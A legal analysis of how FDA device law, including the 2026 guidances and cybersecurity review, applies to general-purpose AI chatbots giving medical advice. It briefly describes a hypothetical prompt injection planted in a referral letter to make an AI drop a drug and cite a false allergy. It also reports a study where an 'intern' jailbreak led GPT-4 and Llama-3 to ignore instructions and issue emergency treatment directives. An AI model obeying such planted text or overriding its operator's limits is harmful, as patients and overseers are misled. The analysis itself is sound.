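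This rule exempts a company from registration but does not change the definition of a device, so it protects developers of general-purpose AI less than it may seem to. An article with no medical intended use is not a device, so its maker needs no exemption. The condition about training also fits chatbots badly. The FDA wrote the rule in 1977 with laboratory supplies in mind, and most people who ask a chatbot about a rash have not been trained to use one.

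The exemption still has some practical effect, because only companies that must register have to file a 510(k), the most common kind of premarket submission. The same regulation exempts makers of components who would not otherwise have to register. A model developer that only supplies other companies could probably rely on this even if its model were legally a component of their devices. The regulation also exempts doctors who make or alter devices solely for use in their own practice, so a rheumatologist who configured a general chatbot to calculate doses for her own patients would not have to register.

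### What Congress excluded in 2016

The 21st Century Cures Act, which made patient records easier to move, also removed five kinds of software function from the device definition. They are in section 520(o) of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (U.S. Code):

- administrative support for a health care facility, such as billing and appointment scheduling
- maintaining or encouraging a healthy lifestyle, if this is unrelated to diagnosing, preventing or treating a disease or condition
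- electronic patient records that do the job of a paper chart, under certain conditions
- storing, transferring or displaying laboratory results and other device data
- clinical decision support, meaning software that gives recommendations about a patient's care, if it meets four criteria

The exclusions for patient records and laboratory results do not cover software that interprets that information. A program that shows the arthritis patient her liver enzyme result falls under the laboratory exclusion. If it also analyses what the result means for her treatment, it loses that exclusion and needs another one.

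Congress excluded certain software functions, rather than whole products, from the definition of a medical device. When a product has both excluded and device functions, the FDA may not regulate the excluded ones, but it may assess how they affect the device functions. This rule is easy to apply to a hospital system with separate billing and dosing modules. It is harder to apply to a language model, because the same model performs both kinds of function and only the wording of a request may separate them.

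The FDA can bring excluded software for patient records, laboratory data and decision support back under its control, but not administrative or healthy-lifestyle software. To do so, it must find that using the software function would be "reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences", publish its evidence and a proposed order, allow at least 30 days for comment, and then issue a final order. The FDA also keeps its authority over any software that meets the criteria for class III, the highest-risk category of device.

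### An antibiotic tool and the four criteria

Most of the argument about medical AI and the FDA concerns the exclusion for clinical decision support. A software function qualifies only if it meets all four criteria:

1. The maker does not intend it to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from an in vitro diagnostic device (a laboratory test on a sample such as blood), or a pattern or signal from a signal acquisition system (a heart monitor, for example).
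2. The maker intends it to display, analyse or print medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as published studies and practice guidelines.
3. The maker intends it to support or provide recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease or condition.
4. The maker intends it to let that professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on any of them when making a diagnosis or treatment decision about an individual patient.

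Suppose a company sells doctors a tool for choosing antibiotics. For a patient with a mild skin infection, the tool reads her symptoms, recent hospital stays and past antibiotics from her chart, then gives the doctor a ranked list of three approved drugs. It links to the treatment guideline it used, shows how she fits that guideline, and notes that her chart contains no recent kidney test.

This tool is not a device. It works from written medical information and does not analyse images or signals. It gives a doctor a list of options, and the doctor has the time and information to check the reasoning. FDA's guidance on the criteria, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), lists many similar products as excluded, including one that offers treatment options for pneumonia.

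Changing one fact at a time produces different results.

| Change to the tool | Criterion it fails | Status |
|---|---|---|
| It names one drug, and no other would be clinically appropriate | 3 | A device, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the rules |
| It names one drug, although others would also be appropriate | 3 | A device |
| It also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection | 1 | A device |
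| It also analyses a photograph of the infected skin | 1 | A device |
| It watches for sepsis and raises an alarm | 3 and 4 | A device |
| It does not show the doctor what the list is based on | 4 | A device |
| It gives the same list to the patient | 3 | A device |

The result for spectroscopy, which identifies substances from how they interact with light, comes from the FDA's antibiotic example. Photographs are a more likely problem for a general-purpose model, because it accepts pictures and text in the same conversation. The FDA counts any picture as a medical image once software analyses it for a medical purpose, even if it was taken for another reason. The tool stays outside the definition if the doctor types "red, swollen, four centimetres across", but it is a device if she attaches a snapshot from the patient's phone and the tool is designed to assess it.

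The FDA draws a similar line between a single measurement and a pattern. One laboratory result is medical information, but repeated measurements of a signal are a pattern, and software that analyzes a pattern does not meet criterion 1. The FDA acknowledges that this is a continuum, and its examples are close together. Software that interprets a hospital patient's daily blood chemistry to suggest intravenous fluids can be excluded from the definition of a device. Software that uses several readings of a heart-damage marker over 24 hours to estimate the size of a heart attack is a device.

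Criterion 4 is the hardest for a language model to meet. The FDA recommends that makers describe in plain language how they developed and validated the algorithm, what data they relied on and how the logic applied to the patient. One of its examples is a tool that ranks depression treatments from a database of clinical studies. The tool is a device because it does not give the doctor the full studies or identify the ones that best match the patient. A language model that retrieves a guideline and quotes it could probably meet this standard. Meeting it would be much harder for a model that answers from its training alone, because nobody can list the documents behind a particular answer.

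None of the four criteria concerns security, so a tool's legal status does not depend on whether it can resist an attack. The exclusion relies on the doctor as the safeguard, but an attacker can interfere with what the doctor sees. For example, an attacker could plant a sentence in a referral letter instructing any AI that reads it to leave the usual drug off its list and give a penicillin allergy as the reason. A doctor who reviewed the basis for the recommendation, as criterion 4 intends, would find a sensible one. She may still catch the error if she knows the patient or checks the allergy record.

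### Patients get no equivalent exclusion

The last row of the table involves no change in the software. Congress limited the decision-support exclusion to recommendations for health care professionals, who the FDA says include nurses, pharmacists and clinical social workers as well as doctors. Patients and the relatives who care for them are not included. According to the FDA's guidance, software that gives them recommendations meets "the definition of a device". One of its examples, a program that calculates a diabetic patient's insulin dose, fails criterion 3 because it is not for a professional and criterion 4 because the decision is urgent.

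The reasoning is that a doctor can compare a list of antibiotics with her training and notice a bad suggestion, while most patients cannot. But the FDA's statement omits a requirement. Software that falls outside the exclusion is a device only if it also meets the basic definition, which means its maker must intend it for diagnosis, treatment or another medical purpose. A dedicated insulin calculator plainly qualifies, but a chatbot that will discuss insulin if someone asks is harder to classify.

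A patient's app can legally be a medical device and still reach her without any FDA review. Under its 2022 policy, the FDA reserves oversight for device functions that could endanger a patient if they failed to work as intended, and leaves many lower-risk ones alone.

### The guidances of January 2026

On 6 January 2026, the day before OpenAI began its ChatGPT Health pilot, the FDA issued new versions of its guidances on decision support and wellness products. A guidance explains how the agency reads the law and what it plans to enforce. It does not bind companies, which may comply with the law in other ways.

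The change with the greatest practical effect concerns tools that give a single answer. In its 2022 guidance, the FDA treated software that gave a doctor one specific recommendation, rather than a list, as a device. The FDA dropped the sentence saying so from the 2026 version but still holds that a specific output or directive fails criterion 3. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) calls the result "a bit confusing", with some reason. The FDA has kept its reading of the statute but says it will not enforce it when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, a policy known as *enforcement discretion*. The FDA's examples include a tool that recommends one specific antibiotic and one that sends a patient with chronic back pain either to conservative treatment or to a surgeon.

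The guidance does not specify who decides that only one option is appropriate. Presumably the maker decides first, and the FDA may disagree later. The number of appropriate options can also vary by patient. An allergy may rule out all but one drug for one patient, while another could reasonably take any of three.

The arthritis program is probably a device that the FDA would expect to review. The FDA lists software that ranks treatment options by type of arthritis as excluded from the device definition. This program instead returns a single methotrexate dose, although more than one is often reasonable because doctors adjust the dose to how well a patient responds to and tolerates the drug. Its maker could try to avoid review by showing a range of doses from the drug's official labelling, with sources. That might well make the program better for doctors, but it would not protect the program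 against a letter in the chart written to manipulate it.

The FDA also moved urgent decisions from criterion 3 to criterion 4, reasoning that a doctor in a hurry is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation. It cited automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's suggestions, which gets worse under time pressure. The move limits the new leniency, because a single-answer tool must still meet criterion 4 to benefit. For example, software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble can benefit, but a version that predicts it over the next 24 hours cannot. The FDA reissued the guidance on 29 January to delete a leftover reference to time-critical decisions from its discussion of criterion 3.

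Lawyers describe the overall change somewhat differently. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that many existing policies survive and finds no fundamental deregulatory shift. The National Law Review emphasizes how quickly the agency changed its mind. The CDS Coalition, an industry group, petitioned the FDA in February 2023 to rescind the 2022 guidance. The FDA refused in January 2025 and defended its positions, then loosened some of them a year later. Both descriptions are fair. The four criteria have not changed, but a company with a single-answer tool may now be able to skip a review it would have needed in December 2025.

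The wellness guidance is more permissive. FDA's *General Wellness* (2026) covers low-risk products that their makers intend only for general wellness. A maker may claim that its product helps with sleep, stress or fitness. It may also mention certain chronic diseases if doctors widely accept that a healthy lifestyle helps with them. The new version adds non-invasive sensors that estimate blood pressure, blood glucose or oxygen saturation for wellness purposes. Cooley's *FDA Opens Aperture for Wearables in Latest General Wellness Guidance* (2026) describes this as a broader view of what counts as low risk.

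The limits depend heavily on wording. A wellness product may tell its user that seeing a professional could be helpful, but it may not name a disease, call a reading abnormal or recommend treatment. The maker of a wristband can limit its product to a few approved sentences. This would be much harder for the maker of a chatbot connected to the same wristband, because the user may well ask next which disease could explain the reading.

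The low-risk test deals almost entirely with physical hazards. It excludes products that pierce the skin, are implanted, or use technology, such as lasers or radiation, that could endanger people without specific controls. Nothing in the guidance suggests that the FDA meant this last group to include software open to hijacking, though one could argue that it does.

The two guidances barely address general-purpose AI. The decision-support guidance mentions "AI/ML techniques" only once, in a list of methods that a maker might have to summarise for doctors. Its short passage on patient-facing tools refers makers to older policies, which the FDA promises to update "as appropriate". The wellness guidance does not discuss AI. In August, the FDA published a separate discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI (FDA, 2026).

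### Excluded software and tolerated devices

A tool that names the only suitable antibiotic is legally a medical device, while one that lists options is not. The FDA has chosen not to enforce its device requirements for the first tool, so neither has been through a review, and a doctor who uses both may see no difference in how the FDA treats them.

The FDA cannot require a security check of a function that is not a device, however dangerous it turns out to be, unless Congress changes the definition or, for decision support, the FDA brings the function back through a formal process. The statute already applies to a function that is a device under enforcement discretion. In its 2022 policy, the FDA says it does not intend to enforce the requirements for these devices "at this time", and it could start enforcing them by revising a guidance.

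The distinction is less clear for wellness products. The healthy-lifestyle exclusion covers only software, and Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026) notes that other wellness products depend on enforcement discretion. But the FDA has also announced that it does not intend to examine whether low-risk wellness products are devices, so some makers may never find out whether theirs are.

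A mandatory security check would be easier to impose on the tolerated devices, because the FDA would not need a new law. But if the requirement rested only on enforcement policy, the FDA could drop it as quickly as it dropped its old position on single-answer tools.

The FDA examines a device's cybersecurity as part of a premarket submission. While the leniency lasts, the maker of a tolerated device does not have to file one, so the agency does not apply its security rules to the device.

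## Whether a general-purpose assistant has a medical intended use

The maker of a program that only recommends arthritis doses cannot plausibly deny its medical purpose, but OpenAI can try to do so for ChatGPT, a general-purpose assistant. OpenAI invites people to connect their medical records and states in the same announcement that the health feature is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". If that statement alone determined the product's intended use, the consumer assistant would not be a medical device, and the FDA would have no authority to examine its security before release.

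Quincy Martin and Alex Peile make the opposite case in Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (2026), a commentary from a health law centre at Harvard. With the limits of the 2016 exclusions added, their argument runs like this:

1. The FDA may infer a product's intended use from its design and the circumstances of its sale, as well as from its maker's claims.
2. A chatbot that links a person's medical records and discusses her test results has a design that shows a medical purpose.
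3. None of the exclusions that Congress wrote covers medical advice to patients.

If all three premises hold, the consumer assistant is a device despite the disclaimer.

### Disclaimers and design

The premise about evidence has the firmest legal support. When the FDA revised its intended-use rule in 2021, one commenter argued that only a company's promotional claims should count as evidence of intended use. The agency disagreed, citing decades of cases in which courts considered evidence beyond a product's label (Federal Register, 2021). In one, sellers of synthetic marijuana had marked it "not for human consumption". In another, people sold balloons of laughing gas in the parking lot of a rock concert, where customers knew what the balloons were for without a label. In 1992 a federal court in Puerto Rico ruled that a company's latex gloves were medical devices, although the company said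 it did not intend them for medical procedures. Its only customer, the US government, bought the gloves purely for medical use.

OpenAI's disclaimer is more believable than these. Hardly anyone bought the marijuana as a room fragrance, but most people who use ChatGPT on a given day want help with something other than their health. Healthcare accounts for a little over 5% of messages. The FDA's examples of designs that reveal an intended use are also narrow, such as a stent whose size suits a different use from the one its maker declares. A foundation model has no comparable feature because its developer built it for almost any task.

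But the FDA does not have to judge ChatGPT as a whole. FDA's *Device Software Functions Including Mobile Medical Applications* describes the agency's policies as "function-specific" and independent of the platform the software runs on. The relevant evidence is therefore how people use the record connection, and few people link their hospital records to a chatbot for reasons unrelated to their health. Judged by that function alone, the consumer assistant looks much more like the gloves.

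Martin and Peile go further, arguing that if OpenAI does not stop people from seeking medical advice, the missing guardrails are themselves an intentional part of the design. This argument is too broad because it would also apply to search engines, which have no such guardrails either. Counting everything a developer does about health as evidence of intent could also discourage safety testing. As Epstein Becker Green notes, OpenAI had more than 260 physicians review over 600,000 of its models' outputs. If the FDA used that work to show a medical purpose, the easiest defence would be to stop testing health answers. The agency avoided a similar problem in 2021, when it said that it would not treat a drug company's extra safety warnings to doctors about an unapproved use as evidence that the company intends that use. It could adopt a similar policy for safety testing of chatbots.

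OpenAI's knowledge of how people use ChatGPT is harder to dismiss, since the company publishes usage figures. The rule's exception for known off-label use does not help OpenAI, because a note in the Federal Register limits it to products that companies may already legally sell for some medical use. Internal plans could matter too, since Sidley lists company documents, and even claims a company never made public, as possible evidence. Outsiders cannot see OpenAI's planning documents for the record connection, though a court could order the company to produce them.

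A developer could still contest all of this. In 2000, four dissenting Supreme Court justices pointed out that the statute says "intended", not "claimed", but the majority left the question open. Lower courts have mostly sided with the FDA.

### What the record connection shows

The FDA's possible signs of a medical purpose include a product name that implies an effect on an organ, such as "CardioCalm". The pilot's name, "ChatGPT Health", was vaguer. The better evidence is that OpenAI built a connection to hospital records and promoted it as a way to understand test results and prepare for appointments.

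OpenAI could answer that its product can inform patients without diagnosing them, as a good leaflet does. For example, a patient who learns from a chatbot that a raised liver enzyme can be a sign of inflammation can take better questions to her doctor. This is a serious objection because the device definition covers diagnosis but not information.

The difference shrinks once the chatbot has the patient's chart. Epstein Becker Green contrasts these products with WebMD, which showed every reader the same article. The chatbots combine a patient's records, lab results and wearable data into a personal answer, and she can ask follow-up questions. Suppose the arthritis patient asks about her raised liver enzyme, and her chart lists methotrexate. A useful answer has to mention that the drug may be the cause, which is close to a diagnosis. She will probably then ask whether to take Friday's tablets.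 Leaving out the methotrexate would make the assistant look less like a medical device, but it would also make it less safe.

OpenAI could also argue that the feature is a wellness product, since the company promotes it for that purpose too. Software does not become a device just because it gives personal advice. In 2024 Dexcom, which makes glucose sensors, added a generative AI feature to its over-the-counter products that analyses users' data and gives them wellness recommendations. Dexcom said this feature needed no premarket submission, according to MedTech Dive. But the healthy-lifestyle exclusion does not extend to diagnosis or treatment, or to a product's other functions. It could cover sleep tips based on a watch's data, but not an explanation of liver enzymes for someone on methotrexate.

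### Why patients matter to the argument

The premise about exclusions is true, but it supports the argument less than it seems to. Congress excluded decision-support software from the definition of a medical device only when it is intended for health care professionals, and the FDA has not extended similar leniency to consumer tools. According to Covington, the FDA proposed in early drafts of its decision-support guidance not to enforce the rules against certain consumer tools. It dropped that proposal from the 2022 version and did not restore it in January 2026.

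However, a product needs an exclusion only if it would otherwise be a device. No exclusion covers a hospital's leaflet on methotrexate, but the leaflet doesn't need one because it isn't a device. So the argument depends almost entirely on whether the record connection shows a medical purpose. If it does, OpenAI cannot rely on the decision-support exclusion, though the maker of a similar tool for doctors might.

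Even if Martin and Peile's view prevailed, the FDA might not review the assistant, because the agency is lenient towards lower-risk device functions. According to Covington, the boundary between the symptom checkers the FDA tolerates and the patient decision support it regulates is unsettled. The consumer assistant could plausibly fall on either side, depending on whether the FDA looked at its explanations of cholesterol or its answers about methotrexate.

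### Can a maker keep a model out of medicine?

Developers such as OpenAI do not choose what people ask, so they could reasonably object if the FDA attributed a medical purpose to them just because a user turned a general conversation to her medication.

The developer chooses which records the model can open, what standing instructions it receives and which requests it should refuse. The FDA already accepts similar restrictions in other software. It may leave a function out of a premarket review if the maker has locked it, but the maker must obtain any necessary authorisation before unlocking it. A chatbot company could try to lock its model out of diagnosis and dosing in the same way, but this would work only if the restriction were reliable.

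Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025), in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, tested a simple version of such a lock. They instructed OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama-3 to act as decision-support tools in a doctor's office. They told the models that the FDA had not authorised them, so they could support a professional's judgement but not direct it. In particular, the models were not to give a specific diagnosis or treatment in an emergency.

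The researchers then asked each model about preventive care, followed by an emergency (cardiac arrest, sepsis, anaphylaxis, stroke or opioid overdose). Finally, they tried a jailbreak, a message meant to get a model to ignore its instructions, in which the user pleaded that they were "just an intern" and didn't know what to do. They ran each of the five scenarios five times per model because the answers vary. They also repeated the whole test with 48 examples from the FDA's guidance added to the instructions.

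| Request | GPT-4: device-like answers | Llama-3: device-like answers |
|---|---|---|
| Preventive care | 0% | 0% |
| Emergency | 100% | 52% |
| Intern's plea, basic instructions | 80% | 36% |
| Intern's plea, with 48 examples | 68% | 76% |

The 48 examples did not change the overall rates in emergencies. Under the intern's plea, Llama-3 did much worse with the examples than without them, though each figure is based on only 25 answers.

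Many of these failures would have helped a patient. GPT-4 recommended epinephrine for anaphylaxis and naloxone for the opioid overdose, as a trained bystander would. Weissman and colleagues judged every suggestion clinically appropriate, which is hard to reconcile with their own list of recommendations, where Llama-3 suggests aspirin for an opioid overdose.

The study leaves open whether a lock can work, because the researchers tested 2024 models with written instructions alone. A developer can add training or a separate filter. Llama-3 may already have had a filter, since in a few of the preventive-care runs it began a device-like answer and then replaced the text with an apology. Newer models may also follow such instructions better.

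The study also does not show that either model was legally a device. The preliminary version, *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices* (2024), described the answers as "noncompliant" and referred to violating the FDA's requirements. The published version instead used "device-like" and specified that the study measured what the models did, regardless of whether anyone intended it. The later wording is better because legal device status depends on the maker's intent, and a model can produce an answer that its maker tried to prevent. Still, a company that has read these results can no longer assume that an instruction will stop its product from giving such answers.

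The results are most relevant to the hospital assistant. Its medical purpose is easier to show because OpenAI had physicians evaluate it on tasks such as medication review, but OpenAI could try to claim the exclusion for software that supports professionals. Giving urgent directives would disqualify the assistant, even under the FDA's 2026 guidance. The consumer assistant would not have qualified even if it had followed the researchers' instructions perfectly, because its user is a patient.

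### The argument applied to five products

| Product | Evidence of a medical purpose | Does the argument make it a device? |
|---|---|---|
| Medical textbook | Its subject, but it gives every reader the same pages | No |
| Search engine | The company knows that people look up symptoms | No |
| Ordinary chat | The same knowledge, plus answers fitted to what the user types | Doubtful |
| Consumer assistant | A connection built for medical records and promoted for test results | Probably |
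| Chat that drifts into directing treatment | The answers themselves, if the maker knows such chats are common | Unclear |

The textbook is the easy case because, although a reader may use it to diagnose herself, the publisher did not design it to take in facts about her and return a conclusion.

A company's knowledge that people use its product for medical purposes is not enough by itself to establish a medical intended use. Search companies have known for decades that people type in their symptoms, and nobody seriously proposes that the FDA review a list of links. FDA's *Examples of Software Functions That Are NOT Medical Devices* includes "generic aids or general-purpose products" because their makers do not intend them for diagnosis or treatment. A search engine that composes its own answer about a particular liver test result is closer to being a medical device.

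A developer could also argue that ordinary chat is a general-purpose product. It does more with a health question than a search engine, but it may have no features built only for medicine. To find that it has a medical intended use, the FDA would have to rely on usage figures, promotion and perhaps the developer's work on health answers, which is weak evidence for such a large step.

The most awkward case is a chat whose purpose changes as it goes on. Suppose a patient asks on Monday what methotrexate does. She then asks what raised liver enzymes mean, types in her own result, and by Thursday asks whether to take her next dose. The model tells her to skip it and halve the one after. Each answer follows naturally from the one before, but the conversation has moved from information a leaflet could contain to a change in her treatment. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges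 of Generative Artificial Intelligence* describes a similar shift in how researchers think about these models, from health textbooks towards tools that influence clinical decisions.

The FDA classifies the functions a maker offers, not individual conversations, so the product's legal status did not change between Monday and Thursday. In two of the drug cases the FDA cited in 2021, judges told jurors to ask what a reasonable person would conclude the seller intended, given all the relevant information. A reasonable person would probably see rare drifting chats as a fault in the model, but might well blame the developer if its own logs showed thousands a day and it had done nothing.

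### People who never open the health feature

The FDA could avoid these difficulties with a clear rule that covers only what a company labels as a health feature, but the rule would miss most of the people it was meant to protect. In OpenAI's pilot, most health-related conversations took place outside the health space. The arthritis patient can also type her liver result into an ordinary chat or upload a PDF of the laboratory report. The model then has the same number as if she had synced her records, but the rule would not apply.

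The rule would also encourage companies to remove the label. OpenAI has already stopped keeping its health space separate, for convenience. If a separate health feature triggered federal review, other developers would have another reason not to build one. That would be bad for security, because a separate space can limit what planted text reaches. A rule based on access to medical records, whatever the feature is called, would be harder to evade, but it would still not cover a result the user types in or a PDF the user uploads.

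Other people can attach medical labels to a general model too. OpenAI lets users publish customised versions of ChatGPT, called GPTs, in an online store. *Generative AI's healthcare professional role creep*, a 2025 survey of that store, found more than 1,000 GPTs for health, over half of which used a professional title in their name or description. Publishing a chatbot as a cardiologist is a fairly plain medical claim, but the person who configured the GPT made it, and OpenAI can say that it only supplied the model and the store. These GPTs had handled about 360,000 conversations in total, a tiny number compared with ordinary ChatGPT use.

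Extending device law to every chatbot that answers health questions would close the gap, but it would cover practically every general-purpose chatbot on sale. Even a new model for programmers would need the FDA's permission, because some of them might ask it about their health.

### Officials, clinicians and patient groups

The FDA's formal position is that it regulates medical devices, including any that use generative AI, but not generative AI itself. Its August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, covers only such devices and does not change policy. The paper includes a grid for ranking risk, but Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the grid does not help developers determine whether their software is a device. The FDA acknowledges that companies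 are using generative AI for many health tasks, "some or all of which" may fall outside the focus of its oversight. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that, as of September, the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, none of which used generative AI.

In an interview reported in Fox Business' *FDA commissioner says non-medical-grade wearable data exempt from regulation*, Marty Makary, then the FDA commissioner, described ChatGPT and Google as "simply providing information" and said, "we're not going to outrun that lion." He was speaking on the day the agency issued its January guidances. He said the FDA would guard against major safety concerns but would not shut a product down over one inaccurate result. He made an exception for companies that claim their product is "medical grade". RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, quotes him as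 saying elsewhere that if a product is consumer grade, "we are going to get out of the way."

This test depends on what a company claims, which is hard to reconcile with the rule the FDA defended in 2021, under which a company can show a medical purpose without claiming one. The reason Makary gave for his exception also applies to chatbots. He did not want people to change their medicines based on a mere estimate, and a patient who skips her methotrexate on a chatbot's advice is doing something very similar.

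Makary's remarks do not bind the agency, and he has since left. *Diamantas backtracks on Makary's policies issued in journal articles* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that in July the acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, clarified that certain policies Makary had set out in medical journals were not official. Those policies concerned cell therapies and personalised medicines, not chatbots, but a television interview has even less standing as policy than a journal article. Little has changed in practice, and in September MedTech Dive still described commercial chatbots as outside the FDA's purview.

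Calls to regulate general-purpose assistants as medical devices predate the assistants' connections to health records. In 2023 Stephen Gilbert of TU Dresden, who studies medical device regulation, and colleagues argued in *Nature Medicine* that chatbots need approval as devices if they give medical advice. MEDICA, a medical trade fair, quotes him calling them "unsafe tools" for that purpose, because nobody could be certain of the quality of an answer or the evidence behind it. The models he had in mind are long out of date. In *Policing the Boundary Between Responsible and Irresponsible Placing on the Market*, Freyer, Wiest and Gilbert (2025) wrote that developers and regulators need to address how to treat health applications built on language models as a group of products.

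Weissman, a critical care doctor, and his co-authors suggest that the FDA might authorise language models for "generalized" decision support instead of one narrow use at a time. They admit that nobody knows the best way to assess the safety of such broad tools. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that she considers commercial chatbots one of the more dangerous uses of generative AI in health.

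Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, wants more oversight of chatbots whether or not their makers market them for health. That would cover the patient who types her liver result into an ordinary chat. But oversight would then no longer depend on intended use. Congress based the definition of a device on intended use, so the FDA probably could not go that far without a new law.

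## FDA premarket review and its cybersecurity requirements

The maker of the arthritis program would probably have to pass FDA review before selling it to a clinic, and since 2023 that review has covered security. This is closer to security vetting than anything in HIPAA. The review has real force over the products it covers, but many others fall outside it.

### Three classes and three routes

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), all devices must meet some general requirements, such as registration, reports of harmful events, and a quality system (documented procedures for designing and making the product). Class I devices, such as tongue depressors, carry low risk and mostly need to meet only these general requirements. Class II devices carry moderate risk and usually must also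 meet requirements the FDA writes for their type. Class III devices, such as implanted pacemakers, carry the highest risk.

A maker that needs the FDA's permission normally takes one of three routes.

| Route | Typical device | What the maker must show |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | Class II, similar to something already sold | It is "substantially equivalent" to a legally marketed device |
| De Novo | A new type with low or moderate risk | General or special requirements are enough to make it reasonably safe and effective |
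| Premarket approval | Class III | The device itself is reasonably safe and effective, usually on evidence from clinical trials |

For a 510(k), the maker picks an older device, called the *predicate*, and compares its own product with it. The two must have the same intended use. Their technology can differ if the differences raise no new kinds of safety questions and testing shows that the newer device is as safe and effective as the predicate. This comparison alone is a poor way to judge security, because the predicate may date from a time when nobody expected it to be attacked.

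A device with no suitable predicate falls into class III by default, even if it is fairly harmless. De Novo review lets the FDA move it into a lower class and write requirements for the new type, and later makers can use it as a predicate. Almost all AI devices go through 510(k) instead. *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026), a count by the consultancy Innolitics, lists 86 AI authorisations for that quarter. Only two were De Novo, one of them for assessing burns.

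The insulin app UpDoc is a good example of a device cleared through a 510(k). A doctor sets a treatment plan for an adult with type 2 diabetes, the patient reports glucose readings and symptoms, and the app tells the patient how much insulin to take. The FDA classes it as a drug dose calculator. Its predicate was d-Nav, an older app with the same purpose, and UpDoc's maker did no clinical testing. FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* entry for UpDoc shows that the agency received the submission on 29 September 2025 and cleared the app on 23 December, 85 days later.

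The arthritis program's maker could try to use a dose calculator as its predicate too. But UpDoc computes doses by fixed rules that the doctor chooses, while the arthritis program returns whatever dose the foundation model produces. The FDA could reasonably decide that this difference raises new safety questions and send the maker to De Novo review.

Most class I devices and some class II devices skip all three routes. They are exempt from premarket notification, so their makers can start selling them without filing anything. Companies can also ask the FDA to exempt a type of class II device, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the agency had been considering this for several kinds of AI radiology software. Exempt devices, like tolerated ones, do not go through the FDA's security review.

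### Approving changes in advance

The FDA reviews a device as it stood when the maker filed. The maker must submit a new 510(k) for any later change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or for a major change to the intended use. The maker initially decides whether a change meets this threshold and keeps a record of the decision. This process suits a device that rarely changes, such as an infusion pump, better than software that changes every month.

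In 2022 Congress authorised a partial remedy, the *predetermined change control plan*. The maker describes in its submission which changes it expects to make, how it will test each one, and what results the changed device must achieve. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device. A later change that stays within the plan needs no new submission.

UpDoc has such a plan. According to FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, the maker may add newly approved insulins, translate the app into Spanish or Mandarin, or take glucose readings from Apple's health software. Every automated test must pass before release, and imported readings must match manually entered ones exactly. The dosing logic must remain *deterministic*, meaning the same inputs always give the same dose.

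According to the FDA's (2025) letter clearing UpDoc, the device becomes "adulterated" and "misbranded" if the maker departs from the plan in a way that could significantly affect safety and doesn't file a new 510(k). It would then be illegal to sell.

Change control plans could solve part of the problem posed by OpenAI's consumer assistant, whose models and permissions changed several times within a year. A vetting scheme could approve some updates in advance and require a new review for the rest. For advance approval, the maker has to be able to list the changes and define a passing result for each. That is easy enough for a new brand of insulin, but replacing one foundation model with another can alter an assistant's answers in ways that nobody listed. None of the changes in UpDoc's published plan involves replacing the software that patients talk to.

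### Section 524B, applied to a patient monitor

Before 2022, the FDA handled device security through guidance and its general quality rules. Congress then added section 524B to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which imposes specific duties on makers of "cyber devices". Section 524B applies to submissions filed from 29 March 2023.

Consider a hospital bedside monitor that measures a patient's heart rate and oxygen level and sends them over the hospital's wireless network to a screen at the nurses' station. FindLaw, which reproduces the statute, gives a three-part definition of a cyber device, and the monitor has to meet every part:

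1. It includes software that its maker validated, installed or authorised, as a device or in one.
2. It has the ability to connect to the internet.
3. It contains technological characteristics, also validated, installed or authorised by the maker, that could be vulnerable to cybersecurity threats.

The monitor plainly qualifies, so its maker must include security information in its submission. The U.S. Code's *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices* places this duty on whoever files, and FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* confirms that it applies to all three main submission routes and two rarer ones.

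The maker must first give the FDA a plan for finding and handling flaws after the monitor goes on sale. Suppose a researcher discovers that anyone on the hospital's network can silence the alarms. The plan must explain how the maker would learn of this, respond within a reasonable time, and disclose the problem. It must provide for *coordinated disclosure*, in which the researcher and the maker agree on when to publish the flaw, preferably after a fix exists.

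The maker must also have design, development and maintenance processes that give "reasonable assurance" that the monitor and its related systems are secure. Related systems include a server that sends updates to the monitor. An attacker who controlled that server could reach every monitor that accepts its updates.

The maker must patch known, unacceptable vulnerabilities on a regular cycle that it can justify. If a critical vulnerability could cause uncontrolled risks, the maker must patch it as soon as possible, without waiting for the next scheduled update. The silenced alarm would almost certainly belong in this second group.

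Finally, the maker must give the FDA a software bill of materials, which lists all the monitor's software components, including commercial and open-source ones. If someone later finds a flaw in a widely used encryption library, the maker can check the list for that library. The statute doesn't require the maker to give the list to the hospitals that buy the monitor.

Section 524B also lets the government add further requirements by regulation and exempt types of device from the section altogether.

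The FDA can refuse to accept a submission if the security information is missing. Knobbe Martens, a law firm, reports that until 1 October 2023 the FDA planned to work with makers on omissions instead of rejecting their filings immediately. If a submission is complete but unconvincing, the FDA can ask for more evidence and withhold clearance until the maker provides it. After the sale, a maker that neglects the required processes or patches commits a prohibited act, and the government can take it to court.

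### Legal duties and recommendations

The statute is about a page long, and makers turn to FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) for the detail. This guidance, dated 3 February 2026, is labeled "Contains Nonbinding Recommendations" on its first page. According to RAPS's *FDA reissues cybersecurity guidance*, the new version includes revisions to match FDA's new quality system rule. The agency issued it under its procedure for minor changes, so the security advice is largely unchanged from the June 2025 version.

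| Subject | What the statute requires | What the guidance recommends |
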